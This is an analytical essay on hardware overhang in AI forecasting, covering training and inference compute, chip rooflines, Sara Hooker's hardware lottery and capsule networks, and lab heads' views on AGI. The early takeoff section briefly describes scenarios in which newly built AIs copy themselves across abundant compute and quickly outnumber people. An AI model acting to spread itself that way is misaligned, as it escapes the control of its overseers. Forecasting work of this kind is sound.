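# Hardware overhang and whether hardware holds back AI algorithms

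## What overhang means and what AI chips do well

In AI forecasting, a hardware overhang is a state in which enough computing hardware exists to run many powerful AI systems before the software for them does. People who think the world is in or near that state believe that what's missing is a better algorithm, which would get far more out of the chips already in datacentres than present methods do. Others believe nearly the opposite, that good algorithms already exist, on paper or in small experiments, but today's chips, networks and datacentres run them badly, so the remaining work is engineering.

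Both claims lead to a forecast of sudden progress. If the algorithm is missing, whoever finds it can immediately run it on a large stock of existing machines. If suitable hardware is missing, a new chip or a faster link between chips could make a whole group of methods practical years after researchers worked them out. A forecaster who expects a jump needs to know which is missing, because a jump from new hardware would be easier to see coming. Chips take years to design and manufacture, and buyers learn their specifications in advance, whereas a discovery inside one company may give no warning and software can be copied in minutes.

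### The meanings of "overhang"

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes a possible "computing overhang", in which computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like general intelligence prove extremely hard to find. By the time someone found them, computing power would be cheap and plentiful, so the new AIs could copy themselves across it and would soon outnumber people. On this account, a delay in software makes the eventual transition more abrupt because hardware builds up in the meantime.

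The definition at the start of this section comes from *Hardware overhang* (2018), a short reference page by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting. "Hardware overhang" has that meaning from here on unless otherwise noted. The definition centers on the number of copies. Once one powerful system exists, many more probably exist soon after, because the machines to run them are already there. AI Impacts contrasts this with a world in which the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so the first powerful AI would cost a great deal to run and stay rare for a time.

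Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the same idea to a different use, in an argument about takeoff, the passage from human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it. A fast takeoff in his scheme lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or more. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives his model as an equation:

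rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance because a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. Recalcitrance could also be very low if everything were ready except for one last insight. *Superintelligence 27*, which discusses a later chapter, concludes that faster hardware progress means a larger overhang and a faster intelligence explosion, with less time to respond and better chances for small projects.

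One participant in that reading group raised an objection that applies to every version of the idea. If hardware is cheap and helps, why would a project reach human-level AI without having already bought a lot of it? Another participant replied that systems below some threshold might be unable to use the extra hardware at all, but conceded that the threshold would then need explaining. The objection still holds for idle hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, and developers who expand at that rate are not leaving useful chips unused. But the objection does not apply to hardware that is in use but used badly, since a datacentre can run at full load on a method that a better one would outperform a thousandfold.

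*Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, applies the term to a similar possibility, that new algorithms will use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did.

Overhang can also refer to the room AI systems would have to improve their own software. A commenter on Zach Stein-Perlman's post about the confusion over the word proposed separating overhang before and after AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work). Before AGI, the overhang depends on how likely someone is to find an algorithm sufficient for AGI before training runs reach the largest attainable size. After AGI, it is the gap between what the first such system gets out of its compute and what a better design, found with AI help, would get out of the same amount. This gap could be large even if every chip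 in the world were in use.

Stein-Perlman, in *Taboo “compute overhang”*, reports that he asked friends what the term meant and got several answers. The most common was that sufficient hardware for human-level AI already exists, a concept he considers useless. The discussion under the post gives the reason. Very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so a claim that hardware is sufficient is meaningless unless it specifies a level of algorithmic progress. He would rather people dropped the term or defined it each time. His best candidate for a standard definition is that an overhang exists to the extent that "the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up". This definition concerns only chips, money and permission, not missing algorithms. People use the term in this sense when they worry that developers would rush to close the gap left by a pause on large training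 runs.

These senses can differ in practice. A company might be able to train a model with ten times its current compute, then find that the model needs so much compute to run that only a few copies can operate. That would be an overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense but not in the default sense. Comparing the compute needed for training and for running a model shows how far the two senses can differ.

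### What it costs to train and run a model

A language model is a large set of numbers, its parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in an existing text. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next, works backwards through the network to find which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes, and moves on to more text. Running the finished model, called inference, leaves the parameters unchanged. The model reads a prompt and produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

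Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying vectors or matrices of data by matrices of parameters. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N floating-point operations (FLOP) per token to run. Training costs three times as much per token. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the factor: after the forward pass, the program needs the derivative of the error with respect to each layer's parameters and also with respect to each layer's inputs, and each of these takes as many operations as the forward pass did. With D training tokens, the totals are:

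training compute ≈ 6ND

compute per generated token ≈ 2N

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used the same estimates for the transformer, the now-dominant network design, which processes all positions of a training text at once. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, so N counts only the parameters active for that token.

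The formulas omit attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with others in the text. This matters little for texts of ordinary length. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of attention compute to all other compute in training as the text length in tokens divided by eight times the width of the model's internal vectors. With a width of about 8,000, attention uses as much compute as everything else only when the text reaches around 64,000 tokens.

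*Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* applies the rule to LLaMA 3-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. Training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies about 15 trillion tokens. On 8,960 of Google's TPU v5p chips running at 40% of their peak speed, the run would take about 44 days. Since training takes 6N FLOP per token and generation takes 2N, the same compute could generate 45 trillion tokens. Over the same 44 days, that is nearly 12 million tokens a second, or more than 200,000 copies of the model each writing 50 tokens a second.

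So a developer who has just trained a model of this kind already owns the hardware to run a great many copies. There is some overhang in the default sense simply because training takes so much more compute than running a copy. The figure of 200,000 is generous, however, because generation often can't use the chips as fully as training does. Systems that work through long tasks also use far more text for each piece of work. NVIDIA, the chip company, says agentic systems use up to 15 times as much as traditional AI applications.

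### Why the chips favour large matrix products

The processors that train and run AI models, called accelerators, are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). *How to Think About TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, describes a TPU as a compute core that specialises in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory. A modern GPU has similar matrix units alongside its general-purpose cores.

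AI chips are designed around matrix multiplication because it involves a lot of arithmetic relative to the data it uses. To multiply two square matrices with n rows and n columns, a chip performs about 2n³ operations but reads only 2n² numbers and writes n². Doubling n therefore multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four. Few other calculations have this property. Adding two vectors, for example, takes one operation for every two numbers read, however long the vectors are.

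The ratio of operations to bytes moved is the calculation's arithmetic intensity, and it determines how fast a given chip can go. Berkeley Lab teaches the relation under the name of the roofline model, and OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool*, part of the documentation of a compiler project for machine learning, has the same formula:

attainable speed = min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

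The attainable speed rises with arithmetic intensity and then levels off, so its graph looks like the outline of a roof. On the slope, the chip is idle part of the time because data arrives too slowly, and faster arithmetic would not help. On the flat part, the arithmetic units limit the speed. The two parts meet where intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth.

For the Rubin GPU, a current chip, NVIDIA lists 4 petaFLOPS (4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) for matrix products in BF16, a format that stores each number in two bytes, and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes a second. The corner is therefore at 4,000 / 19.2, or about 208 operations per byte. If the chip multiplies an 8,192 by 8,192 parameter matrix with the data for one token, that data is a single vector. With 8,192 tokens, the data is a matrix as large as the parameter matrix.

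| Tokens processed together | Operations | Bytes moved | Operations per byte | Attainable speed (teraFLOPS) | Time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (matrix-vector) | 134 million | 134 million | 1 | 19 | 7.0 |
| 64 | 8.6 billion | 136 million | 63 | 1,210 | 7.1 |
| 8,192 (matrix-matrix) | 1.1 trillion | 403 million | 2,731 | 4,000 | 275 |

With one token, the chip reaches only 0.5% of its peak speed because it has to fetch every parameter from memory and uses each one once. With 64 tokens, it fetches the same parameters but uses each one 64 times, so it produces 64 times the output in almost exactly the same time. At 8,192 tokens, the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching.

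As a rule of thumb, the intensity of such a product in BF16 is about equal to the number of tokens, as long as that number is small compared with the dimensions of the parameter matrix. A Rubin chip therefore needs a little over 200 tokens at a time to reach full speed. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* gives about 240 for a TPU v5e and 298 for NVIDIA's older H100. In eight-bit arithmetic, the Rubin chip's listed training speed is more than four times as high and each parameter takes half the bytes, so the threshold rises to roughly 450 tokens. These speeds are upper limits, and they assume that the chip can fetch the next data while it works on the last. The same chapter estimates that H100s and the later B200s usually achieve only 80 to 85% of their claimed peak, and TPUs up to about 95%.

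### Where an algorithm can fail to suit the machine

An algorithm may need operations that the chip does slowly, steps that must run one after another, or data that has to travel between chips. Many designs have more than one of these problems.

Slow operations are mostly those that are not large matrix products. NVIDIA lists the Rubin GPU at 130 teraFLOPS for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, about a thirtieth of its BF16 matrix speed. An algorithm built from such operations is limited to that lower speed even when its data arrives on time, and often it has to wait for data as well. How To Scale Your Model calculates that the dot product of two vectors has an intensity of one half, however long the vectors are. Batching stops helping if every item in a batch needs its own parameter matrix, because the chip can no longer reuse the parameters it has fetched. Unstructured sparsity, in which zeros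 are scattered irregularly through a network, poses a related problem. A matrix unit performs the multiplications by zero that a program could in principle skip, and the doubled speeds that NVIDIA advertises for sparse matrices apply only when the zeros follow a regular pattern.

Sequential steps also slow a chip down, because they limit how much it can do at once. A recurrent network, such as the classic LSTM (long short-term memory), reads a text in order and carries a state forward, so it cannot begin token 100 before it has finished token 99. If an LSTM trains on 64 texts of 8,192 tokens each, the part of the calculation that depends on the carried state takes 8,192 rounds, and the chip processes only 64 tokens in each round. If the chip has to read the parameters from main memory every round, it reaches at most about 30% of its peak speed (the middle row of the table). A transformer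 can multiply the same half a million tokens by each of its parameter matrices in one matrix product.

Transformers lose this advantage when they generate text, since each new token depends on the last. A model with 70 billion parameters in BF16 occupies 140 gigabytes, and a Rubin GPU takes 7.3 milliseconds to read that much from memory. For a single user, the chip can produce at most about 137 tokens a second, although the arithmetic for one token takes only 0.035 milliseconds. Providers get around this by batching many users' requests together. Batching helps less with attention, because each user's earlier text is different and the chip has to reread all of it for every new token. How To Scale Your Model concludes that attention during generation is never limited by arithmetic. So the estimate of 200,000 copies holds only if providers can form large batches and keep each text fairly short.

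The remaining difficulty is moving data between chips, which large models require because they do not fit on one chip. The links between chips, called the interconnect, are much slower than memory. The Rubin GPU reads from its own memory at 19.2 terabytes a second, exchanges data with other chips in the rack at 3 terabytes a second, and reaches the wider network at 0.45, counting both directions. Moving data from another rack thus takes over 40 times as long as reading it from the chip's own memory.

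The roofline formula also applies to links between chips, with the link's bandwidth in place of memory bandwidth. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of two TPUs that share one matrix product. Each multiplies half of the first matrix's columns by the matching half of the second matrix's rows, and then they exchange partial sums over a link of 45 gigabytes a second. The arithmetic takes longer than the exchange only if the dimension along which the matrices were split exceeds 8,755. A larger batch does not help, because it increases the arithmetic and the traffic by the same factor. Narrow networks are therefore inefficient to split across chips, and so are designs that send data to many places. In a mixture of experts, for example, each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back, usually in every mixture-of-experts layer.

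Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write in *How to Scale Your Model*, an online textbook from Google DeepMind, that promising architectures "routinely fail" either because they cannot run efficiently at scale or because nobody does the work to make them do so. The claim deserves some weight because it comes from people who have built such systems, though the introduction in which it appears names no architecture that failed. Fixing the first problem requires different hardware, while fixing the second requires only programmers. Both reasons fit what Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software.

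### Measuring the return on compute and on algorithms

Two measurements recur throughout the dispute. The older is the scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. The error is usually the loss, which is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that followed. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, when they divided the compute well between model size and data. Tenfold compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most new compute on larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a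 treatise on the theory of deep learning, adds a floor below which the loss cannot go and treats the law as a local empirical fit, since different experiments give different slopes. The curve is still useful for studying overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense, because it gives an estimate of how much a sudden tenfold larger training run would lower the loss with the same algorithm. The estimated drop is a modest 11%, and the curve does not show how much new ability would come with it.

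Compute-equivalent gain measures the other half, the algorithm. It is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the compute, its gain is 2. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the gain from the transformer over earlier designs at 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. One reason for caution about any single number is that the gain can depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function f(C): the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Suppose the reducible part of the loss is a·C^(−α) for the old method and b·C^(−β) for the new. Setting the two losses equal gives

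f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C vanishes and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the steeper curve, its gain grows with compute, which makes it a scale-dependent improvement. When Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and transformers, the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one. Their models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so applying this result to large models is extrapolation. If the pattern holds, the same discovery produces a larger gain when more hardware is available, and the overhang argument depends on this. The discovery would also be easier to overlook in a small experiment.

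Compute-equivalent gain counts operations, but developers pay for machine time. This difference separates the two opening claims. Believers in an overhang expect someone to discover a method with a very large gain that runs well on existing chips. Believers in a hardware mismatch, a poor fit between what an algorithm needs a machine to do and what the machine does fast, think that methods with large gains are already known but run so slowly that the gains are lost. For example, a method with a gain of 10 needs a tenth of the operations, but if it runs at 2% of a chip's peak speed where the old method ran at 40%, it takes twice as long to train.

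## The view that hardware decides which algorithms succeed

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) makes the best-known case that a good method can fail because the available machines run it badly. Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues that a method that fails for this reason looks like a bad idea, so researchers drop it and may not return to it for decades. She expects the problem to grow as chips become more specialised.

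### Hooker's argument

Hooker traces the problem to a split between the people who design algorithms and the people who design chips. The first computers each did a single job, so choosing a program meant choosing a machine. General-purpose processors separated the two choices. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and microprocessors became roughly a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. Few companies built special chips for one kind of calculation, because the next general-purpose processor might outperform them. Machine-learning researchers had no say in chip design, which was done in private and typically took two to three years and cost $30 million to $80 million per chip. They worked with whatever ran well on the processors they had.

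The ordinary processor, or CPU, is good at long, varied sequences of instructions. Neural networks need a very large number of identical multiplications that could all happen at once, and CPUs had too few arithmetic units working side by side. Hooker blames the CPU's single channel to memory, which she calls "terribly ill-suited to matrix multiplies". This part of her explanation is doubtful, because large matrix products reuse their data so much that a slow memory channel hurts them less than it hurts most programs. Under either explanation, CPUs were poorly suited to neural networks for decades.

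Chip makers have since returned to specialised designs such as the TPU. This time neural networks benefit, but Hooker worries about other approaches. A chip makes economic sense only if its main use lasts more than three years, so designers target models that already have paying users. Each generation of chips makes established methods cheaper to run but helps unusual methods little. Unusual methods therefore become relatively more expensive, even if they run no slower than before.

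### Neural networks before and after the GPU

Her main example is the neural network. Backpropagation, the step in training that works backwards through the network, was by her count invented in 1963 and reinvented in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, appeared in 1982, and by 1989 researchers were training them with backpropagation. Deep networks took about three decades to become widely accepted.

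Some engineers built parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s. Several, including the Connection Machine of 1985, were meant for logic programming in languages such as LISP and Prolog, which suited the rule-based AI popular at the time. Engineers also built chips for neural networks, but these needed custom silicon and had no consumer market to pay for the next version. Software was also scarce. Hooker finds no language well suited to neural networks before Matlab in 1992, and no good libraries until the 2000s.

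The hardware that finally worked was the GPU, a processor sold to video gamers that applies the same simple operations to many pixels at once. In the 2000s, researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs. In 2012, a convolutional network from Geoffrey Hinton's group, trained on two GPUs, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, according to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo.

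Hooker compares the hardware used in two other training runs. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) used 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores for three days to train a billion-parameter network on 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. One of its neurons came to respond to faces, and others to cats and human bodies. Hooker writes that a paper published a year later solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Her count is too low. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) describes servers with two quad-core CPUs and four GPUs each, and the replication used three of them, for a total of 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs. The GPU system still cost far less, at around $20,000 compared with around $1 million for Google's machines, according to The Register (2013), citing Wired.

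Even in Hooker's leading example, this saving came partly from altering the algorithm to suit the chip. In the original design every neuron had its own connections to a small patch of the image, so the parameter matrix consisted mostly of zeros. The first GPU code that Coates and colleagues wrote for it reached 300 gigaFLOPS on chips capable of more than 1,000. They then changed the network slightly so that whole blocks of neurons connected to the same patch, which turned each block's calculation into a dense matrix product. This raised the speed of the main calculations to between 700 and 885 gigaFLOPS. They also needed InfiniBand, a fast interconnect, because copying a gigabyte of parameters over ordinary Ethernet took at least eight seconds, while the GPU needed only milliseconds per training image.

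### Capsule networks

Hooker takes a more recent example from *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), in which Barham and Isard describe their trouble with capsule networks. Hinton and two colleagues had introduced the first working version in 2017 as an alternative to convolutional networks. An ordinary artificial neuron outputs one number, whereas a capsule outputs a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is in the image, and its direction describes properties such as position, size and orientation. Capsules for parts, such as an eye, jointly determine which capsules for wholes, such as a face, should be active.

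The voting procedure is called routing by agreement. If uᵢ is the output of capsule i in one layer and vⱼ the output of capsule j in the next, the steps are:

1. prediction: ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ
2. share of the vote: cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ)
3. upper capsule: vⱼ = g(Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûᵢⱼ)
4. update: bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ

Each pair of capsules has its own small learned matrix Wᵢⱼ. The function g shrinks a vector to a length below 1 and keeps its direction. The scores bᵢⱼ start at zero, and the network repeats steps 2 to 4 several times. With each repetition, more of each part's output goes to the wholes that match its prediction.

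Accelerators are bad at nearly all of this. The rounds have to run in order, and there are many tiny matrix products instead of one large one. Multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices in BF16 takes 128 operations and moves 96 bytes. That is an arithmetic intensity of about 1.3 operations per byte, against the Rubin GPU's threshold of about 208. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) similarly describes the convolutional version as many small matrix products plus a step that combines them, and reports that standard software usually runs it very slowly.

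Barham and Isard found that convolutional capsules ran reasonably well on CPUs but poorly on GPUs and TPUs, and that much of the problem was the software. To get full speed from an accelerator, programmers write and tune a kernel, a routine for one operation, by hand, and they do this only for the few operations that popular models use. A compiler can generate kernels for new operations automatically, but on an ordinary two-dimensional convolution the generated code was still slower by a factor of eight after an hour's search. The chip could run that operation fast, so the slowness came from the compiler. In another test, a compiler called Tensor Comprehensions did beat hand-tuned GPU code after about 17 minutes, but that was one kernel, and a full model has many, each of which needs its data in a particular order in memory. The best way to run capsules was to use operations that the standard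 frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch already had, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than the calculation required.

Hooker's definition of the lottery includes software, so the case fits it, but it is weaker evidence that the chips themselves were the obstacle.

Researchers have since removed several of the obstacles. The 2021 work on capsule convolutions introduced two ways to speed them up. Other groups have designed custom chips for capsules, and *FastCaps* (2025) describes a version for a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. Newer designs also avoid the repeated rounds of voting, but in 2025, eight years after their debut, capsule networks were still a small-scale research topic. For example, *MSPCaps* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents one of these newer designs and tests it on four collections of small images,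 such as handwritten digits, with a largest model of 10.9 million parameters.

*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason for capsule networks' failure to scale that has little to do with speed. The researchers trained 121 capsule architectures and did not find the hierarchy of parts and wholes that the method is meant to produce. In a network with 16 capsules per layer, those in the second and third layers sent their votes, in effect, to fewer than two of the 16 capsules above them, whatever the image showed. By the fourth layer, only about six of the 16 were active. The training signal fades as it passes back through the layers, so many capsules never learn anything. The network still classified 99.2% of its test digits correctly, evidently without the hierarchy that was supposed to explain its success. The best capsule result the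 paper cites on ImageNet is 60.07% accuracy, against about 90% for the leading transformers and convolutional networks.

A defender of Hooker could reply that slow tools kept away people who might have fixed these faults, while convolutional networks had thousands of engineers working on them. This is probably partly true, but the experiments with the 121 architectures used small images, for which a slow kernel is only a minor problem. Other studies that Mitterreiter and colleagues review found that routing, the part poorly suited to accelerators, did not improve accuracy, and that removing it made the networks more robust to shifts and rotations. Capsule networks are the best-documented recent example of the hardware lottery, but they seem to be a method that would have lost even without the hardware disadvantage.

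### The premise that nobody can check

Hooker does not lay out her argument formally, but it comes to this:

1. Researchers judge a method by experiments they can afford to run.
2. The results depend on how well existing chips and software suit the method, as well as on its merits.
3. Companies design chips and software for methods that already sell.
4. Some methods that do badly on this equipment would beat the current ones on equipment designed for them.
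5. Therefore the field has passed over better methods, and finding them gets more expensive as chips specialise.

The history and the capsule case support the claims about costs and incentives well, and they establish that hardware gives some algorithms an unfair advantage. The favored algorithms might still be the best ones, so the conclusion also requires that some losing algorithms would have succeeded on other hardware. Hooker concedes that it is "hard to model the counterfactual", because nobody can observe how a losing idea would have done on a machine that does not exist.

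A measurement from 2025 illustrates the difficulty. The Reformer is a transformer variant that uses hashing to sort tokens into groups and compares each token only with others in its group. In theory, the computation its attention requires grows with n log n for n tokens, while that of ordinary attention grows with n². *Do We Need Reformer for Vision?* (2025) compares the two on ImageNet-100, a mid-sized image collection, with 256 tokens per image. One pass through the data took the Reformer 517 seconds and the ordinary vision transformer 363. Hashing and sorting add overhead, and ordinary attention has highly tuned GPU kernels. Hardware might explain the difference in speed, but the Reformer was also less accurate, at 74.2% compared with 76.7%, and faster hashing would not close that gap.

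Researchers can partly separate a method's merit from its speed on current hardware by comparing methods at equal data or equal numbers of operations. This works at small scale, but small tests understate improvements that grow with scale, and a method that runs badly gets only small tests. That limitation is the best reason to take the unobservable premise seriously, though it does not make the premise likely for any particular method.

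### How much of the delay was hardware

Neural networks are the one case where the losing idea later got better hardware and won, though how much the hardware contributed is a separate question. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from his 2012 online course, Hinton attributes their earlier failure to computers that were thousands of times too slow, labelled data sets that were hundreds of times too small, and badly chosen starting values for the parameters, which made the training signal die out in deep networks. In the Waterloo slides' version of his list, computers were millions of times too slow, data sets were thousands of times too small, and the networks used the wrong non-linearity, the function each neuron applies to its input. These figures are clearly rough, but at least half of the causes in each version have nothing to do with hardware.

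The training tricks could have come earlier. Hinton says he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams independently invented backpropagation in 1981, got poor results on the first problem they tried, and dropped it. When he returned to the same problem in 1985, backpropagation worked pretty well. In 2006 he and two colleagues showed that deep networks could learn if their starting values were chosen well. Faster machines would have made such discoveries easier by letting researchers try more things, but they would not have supplied the data. The images Le and colleagues used came from YouTube, which launched in 2005.

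Convolutional networks also don't fit well with the view that hardware decides which algorithms succeed. Hinton says they were the only kind of neural network that could make use of several layers in the 1990s, when most of the field had moved to support vector machines, a simpler method with a better theory.

Hooker does not distinguish between ideas that came too early and ideas that lost to a mismatch with hardware. In a mismatch, people could have built suitable hardware with the technology they had, but built something else. One of her examples, Charles Babbage's analytical engine, came too early. Babbage designed this programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, in part because he had difficulty getting parts made precisely enough. It did not lose to a rival design that better suited the workshops of the day.

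The GPU figures allow a rough estimate of how long mismatched hardware delayed neural networks. Based on the prices in The Register, the GPU system was about 50 times cheaper for the same job. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) gives a similar range for a purpose-built chip, Google's TPU, which did 30 to 80 times more operations per watt on neural networks. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a factor of 50 equals about 11 years of progress. At the slower pace implied by Hooker's figure of a thousandfold increase in 30 years, it equals about 17. Mismatch might therefore explain between a third and somewhat over half of a 30-year delay, and less if a shortage of data held neural networks back more than hardware did. If computers in the 1990s were thousands of times too slow, a machine 50 times better suited to the work would still have been at least 20 times too slow.

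The estimate relies on press figures for two systems, one of which was not designed to be cheap, so it deserves little weight. It does suggest that most of the shortfall arose because chips were still slow, a problem that later chips of any kind would have solved. More hardware also did not help by itself. When Coates and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter network on 16 servers, its best neurons recognised faces, bodies and cats slightly less well than those of their 1.8-billion-parameter network.

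People who took part in the revival nonetheless agree that hardware mattered a great deal. Yann LeCun writes in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that the available hardware and software tools have "greatly influenced" progress in neural networks. Bill Dally of NVIDIA, which sells chips, made a stronger claim in Tech Design Forum's *AI is all about low-energy hardware says Dally*. He said that many of the core ideas had been in place for decades and that "progress is gated by hardware". Jeffrey Dean, in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, credits open-source software frameworks as well as chips.

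Hooker's argument is strongest on how people interpreted the failure of neural networks. In 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of support vector machines, bet that nobody would be using big neural networks by 2005. Hinton comments that the limits were practical, not theoretical. Vapnik had mistaken a shortage of computers and data for a defect in the method, as had most serious machine-learning researchers by the end of the decade.

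### Candidates today

Hooker names few methods that she thinks hardware is holding back now. In 2020 her clearest examples were unstructured sparsity and storing different parameters at different levels of precision, and she expected the next few generations of chips to accommodate both. Even the Rubin GPU still does not accommodate unstructured sparsity.

Yazdanbakhsh, a chip design researcher at Google DeepMind, suggests text diffusion as an example of an algorithm that might be better than today's transformers in the long run but lacks efficient hardware. This is an odd choice, because text diffusion suits current chips fairly well in one respect. A text diffusion model starts from a masked or noisy passage and refines many tokens at once, so it does more arithmetic each time the chip reads the parameters than a model that writes one token at a time.

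He and his colleague Jan Wassenberg offer better candidates in a post on Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip architects. One is the fast feedforward network, which replaces a large dense layer with a decision tree. Each token follows a single path down the tree and uses only the parameters at the end, so the work grows with the logarithm of the layer's size. This fits current hardware poorly, because tokens on different paths need different parameters and batching loses most of its benefit. The post also mentions methods modelled on the brain's sparse, event-driven signalling, and Stella Nera, an accelerator design that replaces multiplication with table lookups and additions. Stella Nera is a new way to carry out matrix products, so it would help the methods that already dominate.

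The two engineers acknowledge that deep learning may have won because it improves reliably with more compute, and that improvements compound if everyone works on one kind of machine. They still want chip makers to give up some efficiency for flexibility, as NVIDIA did when it made its graphics chips programmable. To show how much a new algorithm can help, they cite k-d trees, a data structure for finding similar items that brought a speed-up comparable to decades of hardware progress. But k-d trees run on ordinary processors, so the example fits the belief that an algorithm is missing at least as well as it fits the hardware lottery.

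Advocates of these candidates have not yet shown that any of them beats a transformer of competitive size. Even if one beat transformers in small experiments, suitable chips could still be two to three years away, by Yazdanbakhsh's figure for hardware development, and the supporting software would need more time to mature.

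## The view that only engineering remains

Many people who run AI companies think their current methods are good enough to reach human-level AI, and that they mostly need more hardware and the engineering work to get very large systems running.

The claim has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, known algorithms would produce human-level AI if developers ran them on enough hardware, some of it better than today's. This form is false if human-level AI requires even one new algorithm. In the weak form, researchers still have problems to solve, but money and effort can reliably solve them, as they did for decades with shrinking transistors. This form allows for new algorithms, as long as finding them takes a few years of well-funded work and not a rare insight that might come next month or in 30 years.

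### What the heads of laboratories have said

The best-known statement of this view comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. On 31 October 2024, a Reddit user asked him in a question session whether AGI was achievable with known hardware or would take something entirely different. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5 won't be coming in 2025, according to Sam Altman* gives his whole answer: "We believe it is achievable with current hardware."

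Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says AGI Is "Achievable With Current Hardware"*, objected that Altman never explained "current hardware". Altman could have meant the machines that existed in 2024, or any number of machines of the same type. The second reading better fits his reported estimate, cited in Windows Central's *Sam Altman believes AGI is "achievable with current hardware"*, that his vision would take $7 trillion and 36 new chip plants. Altman also did not rule out a missing algorithm. A forum summary of the session, *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024), attributes to OpenAI the view that a breakthrough in architecture might help achieve AGI. His remark is therefore at least as compatible with a hardware overhang as with the view that only engineering remains.

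In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", according to the news report *Sam Altman says "we are now confident we know how to build AGI"*. Later that year, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us" and that the insights behind GPT-4 and o3 would take the field very far. By July 2026, he was naming transistors and electric power as the biggest physical bottlenecks and admitting that he had badly underestimated the need for compute, according to *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of an interview.

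Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, comes closest to the strong form. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he said he still held a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, called "The Big Blob of Compute". He listed what matters: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two items concerning numerical stability. He said clever new techniques don't matter very much. He gave a 90% chance of reaching what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center within ten years. Part of his remaining doubt concerned tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery.

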